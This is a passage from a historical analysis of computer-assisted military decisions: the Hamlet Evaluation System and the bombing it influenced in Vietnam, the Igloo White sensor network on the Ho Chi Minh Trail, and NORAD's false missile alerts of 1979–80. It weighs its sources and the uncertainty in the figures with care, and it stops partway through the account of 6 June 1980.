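The size of the gap depended on the grade. These monthly rates are approximate, because Dell and Querubin give them in round numbers.

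| Threshold | Share of hamlets near it | Chance of bombs or shells in a month, just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| B to C | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| C to D | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| D to E | 3% | 55% | nearly 75% |

Dell and Querubin think planners more often gave hamlets with higher grades the benefit of the doubt. Most of the evidence comes from the first two thresholds, and so from fairly secure hamlets. At the third threshold, the grade apparently made no difference.

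### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin found that bombing had the opposite effect to the one its advocates expected. The advocates thought heavy bombing would weaken the Viet Cong and show villagers that the government would win. The table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount. The average was bombs or shells in 26 per cent of months until the Americans withdrew in January 1973.

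| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | +27 | 38% |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | +25 | 25% |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | +15 | 19% |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | 16% |
| Village government collects taxes systematically | −25 | 70% |
| All posts on the village committee filled | −21 | 84% |
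| Hamlet has access to a primary school | −16 | 88% |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | −13 | 29% |

Guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so the first row suggests that bombing led villagers to join the insurgency, rather than only attracting fighters from elsewhere. Bombing also increased the number of Viet Cong deaths the military recorded. That count is unreliable, but anyone judging by it would have concluded that the bombing was working.

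Dell and Querubin think the main reason was probably anger at civilian deaths. The F-105, a common bomber, dropped half its bombs more than 447 feet from the target, so it could hit a village but could not pick out the insurgents in it. Leaflets told survivors, "Your village was bombed because you harbored Viet Cong in your village". Some hamlets near a threshold were bombed partly because of how their scores were rounded.

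The sizes of the effects in the table are much less certain than their direction. Falling just below a threshold raised a hamlet's exposure by about 4 points over the rest of the war, and the table scales this up roughly sixfold. Based on the published standard error, the increase in guerrilla squads could also plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 49 points. When Dell and Querubin fitted curves instead of straight lines to the data near each threshold, the estimates were similar in size but less precise, and some were no longer statistically significant.

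The estimates also apply only where planners bombed a hamlet near a threshold because of its lower grade. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong headquarters would have attacked it whatever the grade, and the study cannot measure the effect of such attacks. The estimates also exclude hamlets under Viet Cong control, about 3 per cent of the monthly records, where advisers could not collect answers.

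Other research on bombardment is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's study of Chechnya, which found that villages shelled by Russian artillery later saw fewer insurgent attacks. But they also compared areas under the US Army with neighbouring areas under the Marines, who used less firepower and put small units in the villages to work with local militias. Among the 302 hamlets near the boundary, those on the Marines' side had far fewer Viet Cong attacks and better schooling and health care. Although the two services may have differed in other ways, the result fits the findings on bombing.

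### From more bombing to a lower grade

Bombing affected the next grade as well. A hamlet could enter a loop:

1. It falls just below a threshold and receives the lower grade.
2. Planners therefore bomb it slightly more often in the next quarter.
3. Viet Cong activity increases, and the advisers report it in their answers.
4. The computer calculates a lower score from those answers.
5. The lower score makes bombing more likely in the quarter after that.

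Dell and Querubin use this loop to explain why the gap in bombing lasted. The gap was 5.4 points in the first quarter and still averaged 4.4 over the period to the American withdrawal. Each turn of the loop had a small effect, which would be hard to see in any single hamlet among everything else that was happening. By their estimates, a hamlet just below a threshold was about 4 points less likely to be in the more secure of two groups one quarter later.

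The planners had no easy way to notice the loop. If they bombed a hamlet graded C and its grade then fell to D, the new grade seemed to confirm that the hamlet was dangerous. To discover that the bombing had contributed to the drop, they would have needed to compare the hamlet with a similar one that they had not bombed. The unrounded scores could have helped them identify similar hamlets, but the computer discarded those scores.

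### How far to trust the answers

Feichtinger's *Computing Counterinsurgency* (2022) notes that the system was already highly controversial at the time. Hunt, in *New Directions*, a chapter on pacification, reports that President Nixon's White House thought the system's findings vague and ambiguous, and knew that people were sceptical of claims based on the scores. David Donovan, a former adviser, complained in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers filled in the reports hastily or left them to subordinates, and raised the answers over time to show progress. The first complaint is plausible, since Warnock describes having to complete a district's quarterly report on a short posting during the 1972 communist offensive.

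The charge of steady inflation has less support. The Simulmatics study found no upward drift in the original grades, and Dell and Querubin found that the revised scores tended to fall over the period they studied. Donovan may have described his own district accurately, but the national figures do not show that pattern.

Robert Komer, who ran CORDS, the joint civilian and military agency that collected the data, thought officials had made too little use of them. He wrote in 1970 that Vietnam was the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and that academics might have to finish the work. The historian Gregory Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin also quote, made a similar criticism. He thought the collectors had tried hard enough, but the military relied too much on summary statistics without asking what they implied about its policies. Komer and Daddis differ in their sympathies, but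 neither thought the advisers' carelessness was the main problem.

*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later academic analysis of the hamlet records, finds that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had over the territory, as existing theories predicted. This pattern would be unlikely if the answers had been mostly noise.

Bad data could still have distorted the findings on bombing if advisers answered differently after a strike. They might have reported fewer Viet Cong to show that the bombing had worked, or more to justify it. Dell and Querubin checked this against records that did not come from advisers. Armed forces records show that American attacks and large operations were more common over the course of the war around the more heavily bombed hamlets, as expected if security there had worsened. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just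 below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. South Vietnamese officials also kept answering the questions for a year after the American advisers left, and the results were much the same.

### Who chose the hamlets

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, in a wider argument against handing judgment to machines, claimed that computers had in effect chosen which hamlets the United States bombed. The Hamlet Evaluation System is the obvious system to test this claim against. For its first two and a half years, advisers wrote the grades themselves and the computer only compiled them. In a trial later in 1969, the computer calculated the grades, but nobody sent them out. The claim could therefore fit only the period from 1970 until the American withdrawal.

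The evidence from that period gives the claim some support. The computed grade changed where bombs fell, partly through a rounding rule unrelated to conditions on the ground. The planners saw only a letter, so they could not tell whether a hamlet had scored 4.49 or 3.51, which both round to B within a submodel. Because the procedure for assigning sorties was shorter and local officials had given blanket permissions, few people were likely to question a target before the aircraft left.

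But the computer did not produce a list of targets, and no strike followed automatically from a grade. In an average month, bombs or shells fell near roughly 28 of every 100 hamlets in the sample, and a lower grade accounted for about five of them. Even among hamlets just below the line between A and B, planners left about nine in ten alone. Regional commanders set the plans within quotas, and their goals and troop movements also affected the choice of targets. On the scale set out at the start, the grade was a decision aid, because it informed planners and at most recommended some hamlets over others.

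Weizenbaum was therefore wrong about who chose the targets, but right to suspect that a computer's output had influenced the choice. The grade could have this influence without anyone handing over authority, because a planner with hundreds of sorties to assign and little intelligence about most hamlets had few other ways to compare them. Much of the record on targeting remains classified, so it is unclear how individual planners weighed the grade against other information.

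## Igloo White: sensors, computers and air strikes on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam moved men, weapons and food through the mountains of Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, the trail grew in the seven years after 1965 into some 4,000 miles of roads, paths and rivers. To help cut this supply line, American aircraft began dropping sensors beside the roads in late 1967. Computers in Thailand processed the signals to help other aircraft find trucks. The programme changed its name several times, but most accounts call it Igloo White.

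### From a fence to a sensor network

In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, proposed a 160-mile barrier of mines, ditches, barbed wire and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) explains that Fisher hoped the barrier would let the United States stop bombing North Vietnam. That prospect appealed to McNamara, who was losing confidence in the bombing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the barrier would need six or seven Army divisions and up to four years of work. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, called the plan "highly theoretical", though he later forecast an automated battlefield.

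McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who studied defence problems for the government, to examine the idea that summer. According to Nalty, they concluded that the bombing had no real effect on the fighting in the South, and they proposed a barrier in Laos that needed hardly any troops. Aircraft would scatter aspirin-sized mines that would make a noise when a boot or tyre set them off. Microphones adapted from submarine hunting would pick up the noise, and an aircraft overhead would relay the signal to analysts who knew where each microphone was and could send bombers. The Jasons also warned that the North Vietnamese would sweep the mines, trick the sensors and find new routes.

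McNamara ordered the work to start in September 1966. Marines began building a manned section just south of the border between the two Vietnams, but enemy artillery disrupted construction, which stopped early in 1968. The air-dropped section in Laos started operating on 1 December 1967. In its first test, south of the Mu Gia Pass, analysts located truck convoys precisely enough for aircraft to attack them. A second test, to see whether the sensors could find soldiers on foot, had barely begun when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh and the Air Force diverted the sensors to its defence.

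The sensors became known for their use at Khe Sanh, where they helped to direct air strikes and artillery. But *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a history that the Air Force commissioned while the programme was still running, reports that so many sensors went off that analysts could not log them all, largely because of American bombs and shells. The mines worked badly, and by July 1968 the network no longer formed a barrier and was used mainly for reconnaissance, mostly to detect trucks. American intelligence believed that troops walked south on a separate set of paths, and the later air campaigns attacked troop movements only briefly.

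President Johnson ended the bombing of North Vietnam on 1 November 1968, and the Air Force shifted its effort to Laos. It fought seven successive campaigns there, called Commando Hunt, until the spring of 1972. The most intense came in the dry seasons, from about November to April, because rain made most of the roads impassable for the rest of the year.

### One convoy through the system

The most common sensor was a 31-inch spike that buried itself in the ground and picked up vibrations, leaving above ground only an antenna that looked like weeds. Others carried microphones, either on a spike or hanging in the trees from a camouflaged parachute. F-4 jets dropped them in strings along a road. A camera photographed the ground as each sensor fell, and staff used the picture to locate the sensor to within 40 to 60 metres.

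Late in 1969 the Air Force introduced a procedure called Commando Bolt for bombing moving trucks that the aircrew could not see. It worked as follows:

1. The trucks shake the ground, and each sensor they pass transmits a radio code that identifies it.
2. An EC-121, a four-engined propeller aircraft circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet, receives the code and relays it to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand.
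3. An IBM 360/65 computer records how often each sensor has gone off in each minute. It updates a screen every minute and prints the last 40 minutes every five.
4. An intelligence officer who interprets the sensors and a forward air controller, an experienced fighter pilot, decide whether the pattern looks like trucks. They can ask a monitor to listen through a microphone.
5. If they accept the pattern, the computer displays a map of the road. A line called the "worm" moves along it at the trucks' calculated speed, with arrival times for strike points that planners have chosen in advance.
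6. The controller picks a point and a time and radios the waiting aircraft. These usually drop cluster bombs, which cover an area about 3,000 feet long and 2,200 feet wide.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensors are a third of a mile apart and that the first three go off at 22:20, 22:22 and 22:24. The trucks are travelling at 10 miles an hour, so they should reach a strike point two miles past the third sensor at 22:36. But if each time is accurate only to the nearest minute, the trucks could be anywhere from nearly half a mile short of the point to more than three-quarters of a mile beyond it at 22:36. The bombs reach only about a quarter of a mile either way along the road, so they may miss every truck.

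More sensors reduce the error. If the seventh sensor goes off at 22:32, the trucks have covered two miles in 12 minutes, and their predicted position at 22:36 can be wrong by at most about 800 feet, provided they keep a steady speed. This helps explain why the Air Force used strings of 8 to 12 sensors in these strike zones, although three or four were enough to confirm that a truck had passed.

The system also needed an aircraft in the right place. Caine reports that several times trucks were moving when no aircraft was available, and at other times several aircraft circled while no trucks came. The crews flew these missions for only four to six hours a night.

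### What the computer calculated and what people chose

The computer recorded activations, estimated speed and predicted arrival times. People decided whether a pattern was a convoy, whether to attack it, where and with what. In the terms set out earlier, the system recommended a target and a time, and no bomb fell unless an officer called for it. In most other strikes that used sensor data, the link between the sensors and the bombing was looser, because the centre sent promising reports to a command aircraft, whose controllers handled them alongside other targets. A committee also chose where to put each string of sensors, and the American ambassador in Laos had to approve the location.

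During the first dry-season campaign, the centre at Nakhon Phanom directed strike aircraft itself. It could redirect only some of them, because others arrived with bombs and targets that headquarters had already selected. In April 1969 the Air Force returned control to the command aircraft. According to Caine, it did so because the people reading the sensors did not need to be in the same place as those directing the aircraft. But planners intended to give control back to the centre for the campaign that began in late 1971.

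Aircrews in Commando Bolt strikes had little basis for refusing a target, because they flew to radio-navigation coordinates at night and bombed on schedule. Brigadier General William Evans, who was responsible for sensors at the Pentagon, told reporters in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets", and that the Air Force therefore bombed a zone. The two officers at the screens could question the pattern, but their evidence came from the same sensors unless somebody had seen the trucks. The Air Force had delegated observation more than decisions, and the value of doing so depended on the sensors.

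### How well the sensors worked

At first, the Air Force lost 40 to 60 per cent of the data between the sensors and the analysts because of radio interference, faults on the relay aircraft and overloaded equipment at the centre. By early 1969 the loss was down to about 17 per cent. In November 1969 Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, compared the analysts' truck counts with what forward air controllers saw from the air. The counts were very close, although the analysts slightly overcounted large convoys. The comparison is good evidence about convoys that both groups detected, but it could not reveal trucks that neither had noticed.

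*Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971* (Shields, 1971) continued the Air Force's account. Its chapter *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* describes a trial of a new detector that picked up radio noise from petrol engines. Between March and June 1971, the centre placed 44 of these beside reliable older sensors on the trail. On the roads, about 80 per cent of the results matched patterns from the older sensors. Another 12 per cent were vehicles that only the older sensors registered, apparently because diesel engines have no spark ignition to detect. The other 8 per cent were false activations caused by weather and lightning.

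Older sensors also reacted to wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, so analysts usually discounted a single activation and looked for several sensors going off in order along a road. In a ten-day test in January 1970, air controllers with portable receivers read two strings of sensors directly. They recorded 402 activations, which formed 31 patterns that suggested trucks. Crews investigated 15 of the patterns and saw 31 trucks, of which they attacked 13 and destroyed 11.

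Microphones were less useful in truck parks, where vehicles could sit silently under the trees. Operators could switch a microphone on by radio. They heard trucks 6 per cent of the time when they did so at random, and 50 per cent of the time when they did so only after a nearby engine detector had gone off. There was probably nothing to hear most of the time, so the low figure is not evidence that the microphones were faulty. The higher figure is more useful for judging reliability, because it means that half of the engine detector's signals were unconfirmed. Lightning may have caused some of these signals, and some trucks may have stopped or been too far from the microphone.

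American aircraft sometimes interfered with the sensors' radio signals. On 7 October 1970 interference disrupted two relay aircraft for 90 minutes. In March 1971 Air Force investigators examined 29 such incidents and found a strong link with the jamming that B-52 bombers and their escorts used against North Vietnamese missile radars. The centre lost little data, but Seventh Air Force had to replace seven of its radio channels.

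Even when sensors found the enemy, the military could fail to do any damage. From September 1969 the Air Force ran a related network along the Cambodian border, mainly to detect people on foot. In a year it reported 4,178 valid targets. In response, the Army fired 938 artillery missions and aircraft flew 11 strikes, which together caused six confirmed deaths. The guns took an average of 20 minutes to fire, and by then the enemy had usually moved. Thick jungle may have hidden other losses, but the Air Force and the Army lost interest and closed the network.

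The final version of the Igloo White network had 32 radio channels with 64 codes each, which allowed only 2,048 sensors at a time. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a network of some 20,000, which may be the total dropped. Aircraft planted 350 to 400 a month in mid-1969, and at that rate 20,000 would have taken about four to five years. Many had batteries that ran down after a few weeks, so crews had to keep replacing the sensors. Others lasted too long, and nobody could reuse their codes until those sensors failed.

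### What the North Vietnamese did about it

The best evidence on countermeasures comes from American interrogations of captured soldiers and defectors. Shields reports that staff at way stations described the sensors to soldiers and told them to walk slowly, whisper important messages and cut firewood instead of breaking it. Soldiers who found a sensor were to tell a superior, and the sensor was then burned, stabbed with a bayonet or had its antennas pushed into the ground. Most of the instructions concern noise, which suggests that the soldiers did not know about the seismic sensors. But those interrogated had all marched south, so their accounts do not show what truck drivers knew.

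The magazine also reports, without giving a source, that the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the sensors. The urine would have made sense against a chemical detector nicknamed the "people sniffer", but not against microphones or vibration sensors. Other evidence comes from the microphone recordings. In one, a work crew cuts down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches, and the tree falls on them. In another, a sergeant orders a soldier up a tree to fetch a sensor's parachute because he wants his girlfriend to make a dress from it.

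Radio jamming would have been a more serious threat. American engineers recognised in 1966 that an enemy could jam the link between the sensors and the relay aircraft, but they accepted the risk to avoid delay. The North Vietnamese had not tried jamming by September 1971. They relied more on building roads, adding one or two miles a day even at the height of the bombing. Seventh Air Force estimated in April 1971 that sensors covered only 3.5 per cent of the motor roads in Laos. Strings of sensors at mountain passes and junctions could still have detected much of the traffic, but according to the magazine, the Americans did not know about some entire routes.

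### Counting trucks

The Air Force judged the campaigns largely by the number of trucks it hit. Its published totals combined destroyed and damaged trucks. The North Vietnamese might repair a damaged truck and drive it again, so the same truck could appear in the total twice.

Most attacks took place at night, often in bad weather. The Air Force did not accept sensor activity as confirmation of a hit, because a sensor might register the bomb, an exploding load of ammunition or survivors driving away, and analysts often could not tell which. The totals therefore depended heavily on aircrews' reports, which could undercount as well as exaggerate. By 14 January 1970 nobody had observed the results of 64 per cent of the Commando Bolt strikes by fast jets. After 23 attacks on 11 January, crews reported only four fires and one silenced anti-aircraft gun. Photographs later showed 19 destroyed trucks,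 but nobody could establish whether those strikes had hit them.

Several American agencies thought the claims were much too high. Staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut them by 75 per cent. The table applies both discounts to the Air Force's claims.

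| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The CIA said that its agents among the enemy contradicted the Air Force, but the magazine calls the 75 per cent formula arbitrary, and it is unclear whether one rate could suit every season and type of aircraft. The size of the truck fleet provides a rough check. Caine estimates that there were about 1,300 trucks in Laos during the first campaign, with about 275 on the road at any one time at night. Aircraft claimed 27 trucks a day in December 1968 and 44 a day in April 1969. At the April rate, the whole fleet would have been lost in a month. Even after a 75 per cent discount, the season's claimed losses exceed the size of the fleet, so either the North Vietnamese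 replaced or repaired trucks quickly or the estimates were badly wrong.

The Senate staff similarly noted that the latest annual claim greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. But a country that keeps importing trucks can lose more in a year than it has at one time. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later compared the claims for Laos with North Vietnam's truck imports and found a rough match. He considered the claims a reasonable starting point but not proven. The match is weak support because some imports would have replaced trucks that wore out or that aircraft destroyed inside North Vietnam.

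Sensors did not find most of the trucks in these totals. Caine says that they supplied information used against about 25 per cent of the trucks destroyed or damaged in the first campaign. The deadliest weapon against trucks, the AC-130 gunship, had its own night cameras and a device that could detect an engine ten miles away. Its crews usually found their own targets.

### What got through, and at what cost

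The Air Force also estimated the tonnage that reached South Vietnam, which was closer to what commanders wanted to know. Caine compares the first month of two dry seasons:

| Measure | November 1968 | November 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks seen by aircrews | 3,602 | 4,218 |
| Sensor activations | 7,072 | 10,060 |
| Trucks destroyed or damaged per sortie | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Supplies getting through, tons a day | 29 | 12 |

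He calls these "clearcut improvements". More sightings and activations could also mean that more trucks were coming or the sensors were better. The fall in tonnage would be a better sign of success, but the estimate partly depended on sensor data and could have missed supplies that left Laos by an unwatched route.

Estimates of the programme's cost were made before it was built. The Jasons expected it to cost perhaps $800 million, excluding aircraft. In October 1966 McNamara told President Johnson that the system would cost about $1 billion, a figure that included the manned section in Vietnam that the Marines never finished. Neither figure shows what the Air Force eventually spent on Igloo White or the bombing that went with it.

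The relay aircraft were one reason the network was expensive to run. At the end of 1969 the Air Force had 24 ageing EC-121s, which flew ten-hour missions with crews of up to 22. It tried to replace them with the QU-22, a small single-engined aircraft that was supposed to do the work for a fifth of the cost. The engines kept failing, three QU-22s crashed in August 1971, and the Air Force cancelled the programme the following year.

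### Three verdicts on the campaign

Caine judged the system "both effective and accurate in its analysis of traffic", and the comparison of truck counts supports him on accuracy. On this view the technology worked, and the mistake was to measure success by trucks hit. Like the body count, this was a proxy that could improve while the campaign got worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that North Vietnam sends 100 trucks carrying three tons each and aircraft destroy ten, so 270 tons arrive. The next year it sends 200 and aircraft destroy 30. The number destroyed has tripled and the share destroyed has risen from 10 to 15 per cent, but 510 tons arrive. The measure also counted an empty truck returning north the same as a full one heading south.

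The measure apparently also influenced how the Air Force used its sensors. Shields reports that aircraft became available in 1971 to plant more microphones in suspected truck parks because headquarters now gave work that could produce damage reports priority over counting trucks and monitoring roads.

Others consider the campaign a partial success because it made the war more expensive for North Vietnam. American estimates put the number of people who maintained, defended and operated the trail at more than 30,000. Many would have been there without the bombing, but anti-aircraft gunners and repair crews were partly a response to it. According to the foreword to Nalty's history, the major offensive the Air Force wanted to prevent did not come until March 1972, and it failed to overrun South Vietnam. It is hard to tell how much the air campaign contributed to the delay. North Vietnam's allies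 supplied the trucks, so Hanoi probably did not bear the full cost of losing them.

The third verdict is that the 1972 offensive proved the campaign a failure. North Vietnamese tanks appeared in the South that year after travelling the length of the trail undetected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The centre had reported in 1971 that its sensors could not distinguish tanks and other diesel vehicles from ordinary trucks, so the sensors may have registered the tanks and analysts may have taken them for trucks. The sensors also showed a sharp drop in truck traffic through southern Laos after January 1972, when North Vietnam was about to attack. Anyone relying on that count could have concluded that the supply line was weakening.

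The offensive is an imperfect test, because part of the invading army crossed directly from North Vietnam and did not need the trail. But the campaign was meant to stop the North from supplying a large attack, and it did not. Nalty concludes that Commando Hunt only inconvenienced the enemy. He blames the jungle, the North's resilience and its control of the war's tempo, the limits of the technology, and poor knowledge of the trail. His conclusion fits the evidence better than the other two, although it does not establish how much larger the offensive might have been without the bombing.

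The offensive drew American aircraft away to targets in North Vietnam, and sensor operations in Laos ended later in 1972. The United States did not give the network to South Vietnam because American planners had decided that the South Vietnamese air force lacked the people and money to run even a much smaller version. The U.S. Air Force shipped the computers home, and in March 1973 its Saigon headquarters moved into the empty computer building at Nakhon Phanom.

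## Computed warnings of nuclear attack: NORAD and the Soviet RYAN programme

Igloo White's analysts usually wasted bombs if they misjudged whether a few signals meant a convoy, but officers at the air defence command NORAD had to judge whether signals meant a nuclear attack, in half an hour or less. Between October 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's missile-warning computers, and the sensors that fed them, produced several false warnings of attack. From 1981 the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, also used a computer to look for signs of a coming American attack, in a programme called RYAN.

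### From a launch to the command posts

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that the United States relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. A natural event or fault that misleads one kind is unlikely to mislead the other in the same way.

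Four command posts used the data. These were NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The data reached them by two routes:

- The satellites and the newest coastal radars, called PAVE PAWS, sent their data directly to all four posts.
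- The other radars, including those that watched for land-based missiles coming over the Arctic, sent theirs only to NORAD. Its computers analysed everything and sent the results to the other three posts.

A missile launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner than one launched from the Soviet Union, so NORAD had to know at every moment that its communication lines were working. It continuously sent a test message over them in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles.

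Officers at the four posts had three kinds of telephone conference for discussing doubtful signals. They held a missile display conference to look at the data. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever called one.

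| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on a possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

The numbers are high because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference only four times in those 18 months.

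### Eight months of false alarms

| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon | A radar tracked a falling rocket body | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Test data in the live system | Fighters and the President's airborne command post took off |
| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Simulated missiles | Test data in the live system | Missile display conferences |
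| 15 March 1980 | A missile apparently heading for the United States | A real Soviet training launch | Threat assessment conference |
| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at SAC, 9,000 at the alternate centre | Failed component | None |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Failed component | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off |
| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC | Failed component | Bomber crews started their engines |

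Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the October conference by telephone at four in the morning. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated the launch "with high confidence". The Pentagon duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, wrote in its notice *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) that the experience left Odom wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

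### Test data in the live system

In 1979 NORAD was still developing software on its warning computers. Its officers had asked for a separate test machine but did not get one because of a "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). On 9 November data simulating a mass Soviet attack passed from a test into the live system and appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon.

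NORAD sent up ten fighters. The President's airborne command post, an aircraft from which he could direct a nuclear war, took off without him. The officers then found that the satellites and radars were detecting no missiles.

Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive rejects this version, because the simulated attack was part of a software test and nobody could explain how it reached the warning display. NORAD's commander wrote in March 1980 that he was not sure whether a person, the computer or both were at fault.

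Accounts also conflict over how seriously NORAD took the warning. Its officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of error almost from the start. But another document published by the National Security Archive records that, eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The officers who briefed Hart had a reason to make the episode sound less alarming, so the earlier record is probably more reliable.

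The date of the best-known story about these alarms is also uncertain. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his 1996 memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, to 3 June 1980. Gates wrote that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, which fits November. But the hour fits June, when the first false display appeared at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call. The figure of 2,200 also suggests June, when the fault put 2s in place of zeros.

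June seems more likely. If so, the officials who told the *New York Times* in November that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders may have been telling the truth.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, who advised the Secretary of State on Soviet policy, objected to the tone of this reply and thought his own government had become complacent about false alerts.

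The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how test data entered the live system twice more the following March. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as a real one. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch the wrong way during a test. The Joint Chiefs' staff thought he had mishandled the switch, while the Pentagon's head of research thought staff in the United States had given him the wrong order. NORAD recognised both errors at once. For the second test, its staff had warned every user 72 hours ahead, opened a telephone line between them and switched on lights to mark the test. Similar simple precautions might have stopped the November alarm just as quickly.

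### A component that wrote 2s

The next series of alarms came from a minicomputer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. One of its integrated circuits began randomly replacing some of the zeros in the test message with 2s, so a message that should have shown 000 missiles could show 002 or 200.

This first happened on 28 May and lasted six seconds, too short for anyone to react. The alarm of 3 June lasted half an hour. The timeline below combines *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, with *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD paper by Budura.

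| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
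| 26 | The airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The officers doubted the warning because the sensors reported no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts had different numbers on their screens. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. SAC's staff also telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.

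However, nobody at NORAD could see the false message, because NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and it had no display of what it was sending to the others. Its staff could say that there was no attack, but they could not explain why SAC's screen showed one.

### What followed from the rules

Officers gave the orders on 3 June, but standing instructions largely determined them. SAC's controller had to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack, even if he knew the data were ambiguous. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained that SAC had this rule because by 1980 it kept its nuclear-armed bombers on the ground, so the crews had to be ready to leave within minutes. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept some of them in the air, where a surprise attack could not catch them.

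Other steps were closer to automatic. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon, the crew of the President's command aircraft "automatically initiated" preparations for an emergency take-off when they heard of the threat. The aircraft had taxied into position before a watch officer at the Pentagon told the crew to wait, because the submarine missiles had disappeared from his screens. On the scale set out earlier, this response came close to the third level, at which a computed result triggers an action unless someone stops it. The bomber crews' alert was formally at the second level, since the controller ordered it, but his instructions left him little to decide.

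The command aircraft in the Pacific took off because the Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference. Senators Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts already thought the data were false, and that the duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater put the take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, as does the National Security Archive, which adds that the aircraft stayed up for several hours. Budura puts the take-off two minutes before NORAD's formal assessment.

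Brown told Carter that the right people had recognised within two or three minutes that the data were false. But the command posts took half an hour to stand down, and if Brzezinski's call came that night, he did not yet know that the data were in doubt when he was preparing to wake the President.

None of these steps was an attack. Senior military and civilian leaders would still have had to decide to send bombers to their targets or launch missiles, and no computer could make those decisions.

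### The repeat on 6 June

After the alarm, NORAD added software to catch the error if it happened again. Its engineers also restored the computers' 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and trace it. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. The software did not stop the false data, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles.

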